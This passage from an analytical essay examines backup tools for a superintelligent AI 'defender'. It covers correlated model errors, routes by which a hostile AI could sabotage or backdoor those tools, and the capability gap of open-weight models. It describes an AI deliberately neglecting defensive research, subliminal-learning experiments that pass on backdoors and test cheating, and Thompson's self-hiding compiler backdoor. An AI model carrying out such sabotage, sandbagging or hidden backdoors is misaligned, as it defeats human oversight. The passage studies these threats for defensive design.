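Forecasting shows a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. At the average correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated.

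Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. If people's errors really are less correlated than models' errors, adding people to a panel of models would bring in more independent judgement than adding another model. The forecasting community whose questions Spiro used was also much more accurate than any of the three models. However, the human range comes from a different study, and some correlation is unavoidable because sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction when an event they all thought unlikely happens. Spiro also found signs that the models had picked up existing human biases. People's errors before ChatGPT's release followed nearly the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, although the comparison covered only five topics.

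### Does it matter why they fail together?

How much correlation researchers find between models' errors depends on the baseline they use. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). The earlier baseline treated all questions as equally hard. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary by question, most of the excess agreement in the multiple-choice data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. The models might therefore have failed together mainly because some questions were harder than others.

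The amount of excess agreement measured also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models on their own, they found almost no excess agreement, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. This happens because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how the models do on it, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it simply look hard. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

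This is an important criticism of claims that AI models are too alike, but it does not make a backup any safer. Knight and Leveson wrote that, from an operational viewpoint, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". Eckhardt and Lee's formula already assumes that the versions share nothing except the difficulty of the problems, so there is no excess agreement, but both versions in the example above still fail on 2.5% of problems.

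The remedy depends on why the models fail together. If two models share a blind spot because they learned from the same data, a model trained on different data could catch what they miss. If a problem is hard for every model because the available measurements contain too little information, another model will not help, and people need a new kind of measurement.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes a related distinction for models trained on a single dataset. Some mistakes come from chance during training, and retraining can produce a model that does not make them. Others come from gaps in the data, which every model trained on that data is likely to share. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a dangerous type. A dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 3,000 cases the chance falls to 5%, but retraining on the original 1,000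 any number of times leaves it at 37%.

Even separately collected sets of past cases would contain no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. The tools' builders would need to use simulations, laboratory work or physical reasoning, and to do this work separately from the defender's builders. Training the tools on the defender's outputs would undermine their independence from it.

### How often would the tools succeed after the defender had failed?

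A tool's overall success rate says little about its value as a backup. What counts is

P(tools succeed | defender failed)

which is the share of the defender's failures in which the tools would have succeeded. This share depends heavily on the type of failure.

The cause of an outage in the defender usually has nothing to do with the threat, so the backup tools face the ordinary mix of threats. If they normally stop 80 out of 100, they will stop about 80 out of 100 during the outage. This does not hold when an attacker causes the outage in order to strike during it.

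When the defender misses a threat, the tools face only what a stronger system has failed to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 90,000 easy threats and 10,000 hard ones. The defender misses 90 of the easy threats (one in 1,000) and 1,000 of the hard ones (one in ten). The tools use the same data and similar methods, and can stop 88% of the easy threats and 8% of the hard ones, or 80% of all threats. But of the 1,090 threats that the defender misses, they stop only 79 easy ones and 80 hard ones, or about 15%.

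A second set of tools is much less impressive. It uses a different kind of measurement and stops half of all threats, easy or hard.

| | Success in an outage | Success after a missed threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that work like the defender | 80% | 15% |
| Tools that use different measurements | 50% | 50% |

The first set is better in an outage and the second is far better after a missed threat, so there is reason to include both in a fallback layer. Choosing one by overall score would mean picking the first set and losing most of the protection against missed threats.

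Even 15% may be too high, because the calculation treats all hard threats alike, and the ones that defeat the defender are probably the hardest. If attackers design threats to get past the best available detection, tools that work the same way might stop almost none of them.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, two programs did not handle the 180-degree case. Because they were built differently, this mistake made one fail 231 tests and the other only 37, all of which the weaker program also failed. The weaker program would therefore have been useless as a backup for that fault, even though it was right on more than 99% of all tests. The stronger program would have corrected the weaker one in 194 of its 231 failures.

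Weaker backups have done better elsewhere. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which adding a second version, which did not need all the functions of the first, prevented about 70% of the first version's failures. The Space Shuttle's reduced backup would also have coped with some of the primary's dangerous faults. But these primaries failed because of programming errors, often in situations that a simpler program could handle easily, so their failures were more like outages than missed threats. A superintelligent defender might also have strange faults of this kind, in which case weaker tools could be surprisingly effective.

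The conditional rate would be hard to measure for a real defender. The natural test is to run the tools on threats that the defender has missed, but a good defender would miss few. If the tools stopped none of ten known misses, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. People could create more cases by staging threats and keeping those that the defender missed.

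They would also need to hold back some of those cases. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If engineers correct the defender and the tools using the same exercises, any faults the exercises miss are likely to remain in both. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 entry tests to avoid filtering out the common faults.

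If the defender turns hostile, the tools' past success rates don't predict how well they would do against it, because the defender could look for the threats they handle worst and choose those.

### What carries over from voting to a weaker backup

Most of these experiments combined systems of roughly similar ability, while the tools would be much weaker than the defender. The reasons for failing together still apply, because Littlewood and Miller's formula allows one system to be worse than the other, and shared specifications, data or measurements can affect a weak system as easily as a strong one. The advice to vary models and methods also still applies.

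While the defender is working, people should not let weaker tools overrule it by majority vote. Suppose the defender is right 99% of the time and two tools are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among the three would be right only about 96% of the time, because the tools would sometimes outvote the defender when it was correct. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar result even with models closer in accuracy. Their strongest model was right 98% of the time on its own, while the best combination of two models was right 97% of the time.

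A backup that is used only after the defender fails avoids this problem, but someone has to notice the failure. The tools might do this by checking the defender's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of checking by having some models grade others. The graders overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Weaker tools checking the defender would therefore approve the mistakes they shared with it and object to many of its best decisions.

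Nuclear engineers use a design that suits unequal systems better. In a reactor protection system with two separate channels, either one can trigger a shutdown, so a dangerous condition gets through only if both fail to detect it. Bishop compares a similar "fail-safe pair", which shuts down if its two versions disagree, with a three-way vote. If each version has a 90% chance of containing no faults, the pair has a 99% chance of being safe and the vote has a 97% chance.

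This works for a reactor because shutting down is safe and happens rarely. Tools that were wrong 20% of the time would often disagree with the defender. If the defender were wrong 1% of the time and the errors were independent, about 96% of disagreements would be the tools' mistakes, and staff would soon learn to ignore the tools. A disagreement could still justify a small step, such as a second laboratory test or a closer look by a person, but it would rarely justify closing borders or switching off the defender.

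## Could the superintelligent defender shape or sabotage the tools?

The tools could fail when the defender does because the same problems are hard for both, and also because the defender may have helped to make the tools. A superintelligence that had worked for people for years would probably have written software, produced data and guided research across the economy, including for whoever was building the tools.

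This influence could do harm even if the defender isn't hostile. A defender that later suffers an outage has no reason to damage the tools, so the worst it is likely to pass on is an ordinary bug. One that later misses a threat could also pass on its blind spots. Deliberate sabotage is a danger only if the defender is hostile. Copies of the tools that people sealed away while it was still trustworthy would be free of sabotage, but if it had been hostile all along, people would have to suspect everything it had worked on.

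### The routes into a separate tool

The defender could probably influence the tools most broadly through their training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models now write training examples, filter the text used to train new models, label which answers people would prefer and judge outputs. People or hand-written rules used to do these jobs. A company could therefore train a tool from scratch with its own staff and still let the defender choose much of what the tool learns.

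Distillation is more direct, because it trains the tool to imitate the defender. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation as prevalent in language-model development. The builders of a fallback layer would be tempted to use it, because it can make a small model good with little compute.

AI systems also write much of the software that developers use to build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Google's engineers still have to approve that code, but at Anthropic human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated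 Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. It helps catch honest mistakes but would do little to stop sabotage, because a hostile model could approve its own work.

AI is also taking over research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude also helped produce these figures by investigating how staff did each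 type of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of the AI agents' work each week for a further check, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

The defender could interfere with the tools at the lowest level, through hardware. If it ran the data centres, it could alter a tool's files while people trained or stored the tool there. If it designed the chips, it could build in a flaw that no inspection of the software would reveal.

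A defender could also weaken the tools by leaving work undone. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised this in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo posted on LessWrong in 2025. Demski argued that if the AIs planning a takeover were also the ones developing defensive technology, they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce poor versions of it.

Tom Davidson replied that this might give the AI away. Staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own 50 separately. If the experts came up with a great idea that the AI had missed, staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because the AI could run plenty of showy projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans, and people would never agree that the gaps proved bad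 intent. He accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, instead of a few junior employees. Davidson's comparison is easy enough to do routinely, but it can only reveal that the AI left out an idea if human experts can think of that idea themselves.

### How a trait can pass through a list of numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that training the tools on the defender's data is unsafe even after their builders remove anything suspicious. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated data.

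In the first of them, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on the numbers without seeing the instruction, often came to prefer owls too. The change can affect a student's whole manner. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's reply.

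Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and that the teacher's trait amounts to a small change d in them. This changes the teacher's outputs, on any subject, by about Jd, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step towards those outputs, and training measures the mismatch by squared error, the student's parameters change by about ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

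d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A positive overlap means that the student has moved towards the teacher's trait, and the formula never gives a negative overlap, whatever the training data was about. A student that started with different parameters has a different J, so the argument does not apply to it.

Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was producing the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, which would explain why traits pass less easily between them.

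In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits closer to sabotage than a love of owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students from the same base model on number sequences it generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. Such a rule is called a backdoor, and a test without women's names would have missed it. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

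These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as well as the text it produced, which is an unusually rich signal. A student that learned from the text alone still picked up the French backdoor, but it needed 50 times as many examples and reached 17% at best.

The common-sense precaution of changing the model as little as possible during training may not work either, and Feng and colleagues found that it can make the problem worse. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training was restricted to a very small set of adjustments.

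Humans could also test the finished tool for the defender's known faults. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that student models often pick up a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In about three-quarters of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. A tool could therefore pass a test for the defender's exact fault and still have a related one.

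### Does it pass between unrelated models?

If traits passed only between copies of one model, people could protect the tools by building them from a different model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different parameters, but later results conflict.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in a text. They then trained a second copy of Qwen on the first one's answers to unrelated questions, and its counting score rose from 27% to as much as 60%. Nemotron, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, while a comparison model whose teacher had no special training scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 81% when trained on it directly.

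In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied one shared property at a time across many thousands of training runs and found some transfer in every case. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group whose teachers had no such preference.

| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
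|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes in one family | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between different architectures is small but real. There were 774 successful runs, and chance alone would rarely have produced more than 229. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

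The two findings may be compatible, because a weak effect in one run out of seven is easy to miss in a test of a single pair of models. The studies also tested different things, as Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a skill, while Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for certain animals, trees and colours.

Using different models for the teacher and student gave no consistent protection when Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Part of this is ordinary leakage, since a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions one. When the researchers hid the probabilities of animal names in one such pair, the transfer almost disappeared.

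These experiments are far removed from the case of a superintelligent defender. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed tests used a model with 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and some of their strongest results between different models came after they had trained the student long enough to damage its general use of language. Nobody has shown that a complex disposition, such as a tendency to overlook one kind of pathogen, would pass between unrelated models through unrelated data.

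However, none of the teachers was trying to influence its student. A hostile defender could choose training data for that purpose without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which passes on a bias by choosing examples from an existing dataset. The method instructs the teacher to hold the bias, then keeps the pairs of answers for which that instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. Tang and colleagues cite it as working across model families. A different architecture is therefore worth having, but it would be much safer to keep the defender's output out of the training data and give the defender no part in choosing that data.

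### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could carry a backdoor that appears nowhere in any source code:

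1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes again.
3. The attacker compiles and installs this version, then restores the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source does not help, because the corrupt compiler puts the changes back. Thompson added that the same trick could be hidden at a lower level, even in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to detect. A defender that had written or maintained the compilers could use this trick against every program in the fallback layer.

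David Wheeler developed a partial answer, diverse double-compiling, and set it out most fully in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result will contain different instructions from the suspect, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
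3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, it and the compiler from step 1 are two translations of the same source, so they should produce identical files when they compile that source. A mismatch means tampering or a mistake in the set-up. The method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time and can reproduce itself exactly. The second compiler can have faults, even backdoors, as long as they do not affect this job. Wheeler used the method to check GCC, a widely used compiler, and to expose a deliberate backdoor in a Lisp compiler.

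For a fallback layer, the second compiler and the computer it runs on could both predate the defender. A match would still prove only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so if the defender wrote that code, people would still have to find anything it had hidden there.

AI models are harder to check in this way. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and training data. If training gave identical results each time, people could repeat it on separate machines and compare the files, which would reveal tampering during the original run. But nobody can read billions of pages of data the way a programmer reads source code, and, as with the number lists, reading the data may not reveal a hidden trait anyway.

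### Building the tools before the defender, or apart from it

The surest way to prevent the defender from tampering with a tool is to finish the tool before the defender exists. People could store copies offline in several places, on media that nobody can rewrite, and compare them from time to time. The defender could still study the tool and learn its weaknesses, but it couldn't add any. The main drawback is that a tool left unchanged becomes outdated.

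A tool from the defender's line of models might also share a fault that is older than the defender. AI models help to build their successors, so an ancestor of the defender may have written the tool's code or selected its data. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build new ones. A cautious builder would choose tools from another line, or from before AI wrote most of the code, although those older tools would be the least capable.

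A second approach is to keep building new tools but separate the whole process from the defender. The builders would need text archived before the defender started writing, new measurements from instruments it does not run, and chips it did not design. This keeps the tools up to date, but it is expensive and easy to compromise. An engineer who asks the defender to fix a bug in the training program reopens a route for it to influence the tools. Partial separation would still help if the defender had missed a threat, since the tools would only need to avoid copying its mistakes, but a hostile defender might need only one open route to sabotage them.

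Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed using a superintelligence to produce limited tools that do not inherit its plans. Drexler uses "distillation" to mean compressing a system, not imitating its outputs. The AI first produces the smallest program that can still learn. Compression removes facts about the world because they take up space, and a plan to act in the world cannot survive without them. People then teach each copy one narrow subject, controlling what information it receives, and can reset it after each task so that it does not accumulate more information.

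Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside parts that the program needs. He answers that compression would replace those parts with fresh, compact ones: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." However, the system doing the compressing may be the one that people distrust. In that case, Drexler would go back to a version saved before any trouble began. Like freezing, that works only if people know when the system was still safe.

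### Accepting work without trusting its author

The third approach lets the defender help, but accepts its work only with a machine-checked proof. It relies on proofs being routine to check even when they are extremely hard to find. A checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, so the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never touching memory outside its own area. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone has altered the program so that it breaks the rule, no valid proof can exist. A defender could use this method to supply the fallback layer with secure operating systems or control software for pumps and power stations, and people would have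 to trust only the checker and the rule.

A proof needs an exact mathematical statement of what is being proved, and much of what the tools must do can't be stated that way. Nobody can write down "gives honest advice during an epidemic" in a form that a checker could use. A proof about a vaccine would depend on a model of the human body that might be wrong. People would therefore have to rely on freezing or separation for the general AI models in the fallback layer.

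### Could the defender poison even proven work?

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thinks proofs would not help against a hostile superintelligence. The discussion was about making deals with one, which might involve asking it for tools to verify that it would keep its word. Ruthenis replied that any such tools would be "poisoned in some manner". He thinks that even if people demanded mathematical verification, the superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checkers, or flaws in human thinking that made people misunderstand what the tools did.

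Bugs in proof checkers are a concern. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues noted in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a leading proof system. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement, and a superintelligence would presumably find more of them than people have.

But a checker can be small and old. Metamath, a simple proof language, has a checker written in a few hundred lines of Python, which one person can read in an afternoon. A small checker has fewer places for a bug. If it also dates from before the defender, the defender cannot have planted a bug in it and can only look for bugs left by accident. Different people have written Metamath checkers in different programming languages, and a false proof would have to pass every checker in use. The programmers may have made the same mistake, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment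 did, but using several checkers still makes the attack considerably harder.

The checker also needs a compiler and a computer, so Thompson's problem applies here too. People could run the checker on several old machines with different processors. Those machines should have no network connection, because a proof is a file, and a cleverly built file might take over the computer that reads it even if the checker's logic is sound.

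None of this helps if people ask for the wrong thing. In Sha's sorting task, a program that always returns an empty list would pass if people required a proof that the output is in order but forgot to forbid deleting items. That omission is easy to see, but a similar one would be harder to see in the far longer requirements for an operating system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproven code that connected each system to the outside world, and none were in the protocols that the proofs covered. A hostile supplier would look for opportunities in the same places.

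People can narrow these gaps by writing the requirements themselves, reusing short ones that experts have studied for years, and testing them on programs they have deliberately broken. They could also follow Drexler's idea of preferring the shortest program that meets the requirements, which would leave less room for anything extra. These precautions are most convincing for a small program with one clear job, such as a valve controller that must never exceed a set pressure. Even there, the proof covers only what the program does with its sensor readings, so people would still need a pressure gauge that the defender could not falsify.

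## How capable could the tools be, and would people be ready to use them?

Keeping the defender away from the tools limits how capable they can be, because their builders cannot use the best AI available. The closest thing to such a tool today is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot alter or withdraw copies already downloaded. The most capable models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough first estimate of the capability gap.

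### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They range from tasks suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

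The longer figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even at release. The open-weight models were cheaper. A full run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so running many copies in a fallback layer could be affordable.

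AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks have no active defenders. When a model stalls, it is also unclear whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The testers did not tune the open-weight models, which might otherwise have done slightly better, and they tested only cybersecurity skills. They also warned that the result cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

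In July 2026, a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, found that Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly less capable than the newest closed models. But by late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete, working attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to do that with sophisticated attacks, only five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3.

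For general ability, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Such figures vary with the test and the day. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. The same exercise on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag that had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a related index and found the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it 29 days earlier.

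All these comparisons use publicly available models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the best AI in existence is longer.

According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, open-weight models still lack the reliability to keep a long operation on course and adapt to setbacks, more than they lack knowledge of cybersecurity. This may matter less in a fallback layer, because people direct the tools and could split a long job into short ones, though the work would then be slower and need more staff.

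### What fits on an ordinary computer

A layer that ran only in a few large data centres would be easy to lose, so it matters how good a model can be on hardware that people already own. In the latest estimate, which uses data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

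AI models that run on a laptop have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a top-end laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability, rose from 10 to 47, while the maximum memory stayed the same. But these scores are for full-precision versions. To fit a model on a laptop, people usually have to store its parameters less precisely, which typically lowers the score by 1 to 3 points and sometimes more. Long documents also use up memory and can slow the model by 30 to 50%.

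Speed could be a bigger handicap than accuracy. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for one attempt at a narrow task. A laptop would take about 14 hours to write that many at 50 tokens a second, and nearly six days at 5 tokens a second. Much of the total is probably text that the model reads, which goes faster, but a team fighting an outbreak would have thousands of such tasks. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs an enormous model with only 25 GB of memory, but slowly. People would therefore need some larger machines of their own as well as laptops.

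### Why a lag in months says little about a superintelligence

A lag only becomes a capability gap once we know how fast the leader is improving. If the leading AI's ability doubles every D months and the tools follow L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in human working hours. It puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. The same lag means something very different if progress speeds up, as it might if AI systems took over most AI research:

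| Doubling time of the leading AI | Its lead over tools 4.4 months behind |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
| 1 week | over 500,000 times |

The lower rows are arithmetic, not forecasts, and nobody knows whether task length would still be a sensible measure at that point. The lag might not stay at 4.4 months. If the leading AI does the research that improves it, developers who refuse its help will probably fall further behind every month. People may also deliberately stop improving the tools at the most capable level they are confident of controlling, in which case the lag would grow by a month each month.

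Even a large lead of closed models over open ones may matter little in an outage. Mozilla found that either the open or the closed model was adequate for tasks of under eight hours. If most of the emergency work is tasks of that length, the tools would be good enough.

### Clean tools age, and current tools may not be clean

Today's open-weight models may trail the leading models so closely partly because of copying. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's AI, and suggests that Kimi K3's weak results on cyber tasks fit the accusation. If Kratsios is right, part of Kimi's ability comes from a system that it might one day have to replace. Tools built without copying the defender would then trail it by more than today's open-weight models trail the leading ones.

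Freezing the tools protects them from later tampering, but they fall behind quickly. On Mozilla's trend, a model that was 4.4 months behind the leading models when people sealed it would be 16.4 months behind a year later, and the leading models would handle tasks about eight times as long as it could. After three years, they would handle tasks about 160 times as long. A frozen model would also lack information about viruses discovered since it was sealed, and about power stations and networks that the defender had redesigned. Staff could give it the current manuals during the emergency, but the defender might have written them.

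Updating the tools keeps them from going out of date, but it also reopens the routes by which the defender could influence them, such as training data and code. As a compromise, builders might make a new version every two years, using only checked data, and keep the old version in service until the new one had passed its tests. The tools would then be about a year old on average, plus the time needed for building and testing. A longer interval would give something harmful fewer chances to get in, but the tools would be more out of date.

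How often a tool needs updating depends on its job. Orbits follow the same laws every year, so an asteroid program might need little more than new observations. A network defence tool could be out of date within months, since attackers can download models as good as the best ones from the previous spring. The need for updates is a good reason to use narrow tools where possible, because people can update one without changing the rest. Narrow tools also need less data, which makes the data easier to keep clean, but they cover only the jobs that somebody foresaw.

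Keeping several generations of the general models seems the best protection. Suppose builders seal a copy every year and keep the last five, then discover that the defender has been hostile for two and a half years. The three- and four-year-old copies are free of its sabotage. If it had been hostile for six years, none of the five would be safe, so people should also keep a copy from before the defender existed, however weak it becomes by comparison.

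After an ordinary outage, staff would use the newest generation. If they suspected sabotage, they would use an older, less capable one. They could also put the same questions to every generation. If only the newest classified a certain type of virus as harmless, staff would have reason to examine its training data, though it might simply be more accurate. Generations from one developer are likely to share blind spots, so keeping several protects better against tampering than against accidental errors.

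### Power, parts and data

Sloan (2025), in *What happens when the intelligence goes out?*, describes an ice storm in northern Michigan that left Sloan's parents without power for two weeks. Their lights stayed on because they had a generator that ran on the same tank of gas as their heating. Sloan imagines local AI models as similar backups, so that when the network fails, people's devices still work but are "just dumber". But Sloan doubts that computing is heading that way, since for a decade it has moved out of people's devices and into data centres.

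The laptop results partly resolve that doubt, since capable models now fit on devices that people can own. The remaining task is to get people to install and maintain them. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* recommends packing an open model on a flash drive in the emergency bag that people in south Louisiana keep ready. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) points out that millions of American laptops and other devices contain AI chips that sit idle most of the day, and proposes combining them with data centres. For a fallback layer, the software that shares out the work would have to run without those data centres, and people would have to install it beforehand.

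The generator in Michigan worked because it did not need the grid. People could check each part of a fallback layer by tracing what it depends on until they reach something that works alone or come back to the defender. Computers need electricity, and the defender may be balancing the grid from second to second. An epidemic model needs case reports, which hospitals may be sending only to the defender. A plan that relies on a vaccine needs a factory that people can run themselves, with spare parts from other such factories. A closed plant soon loses its trained staff and suppliers, so some plants would have to keep producing under human control, even though the defender could do the work more cheaply.

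This work does not all have to be centralised. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that households, firms and local governments can each add to a country's resilience to AI failures, drawing on civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after September 2001. Local preparation also helps avoid a common-cause failure, provided that towns do not all buy the same equipment from the same supplier.

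### Why people have to practise

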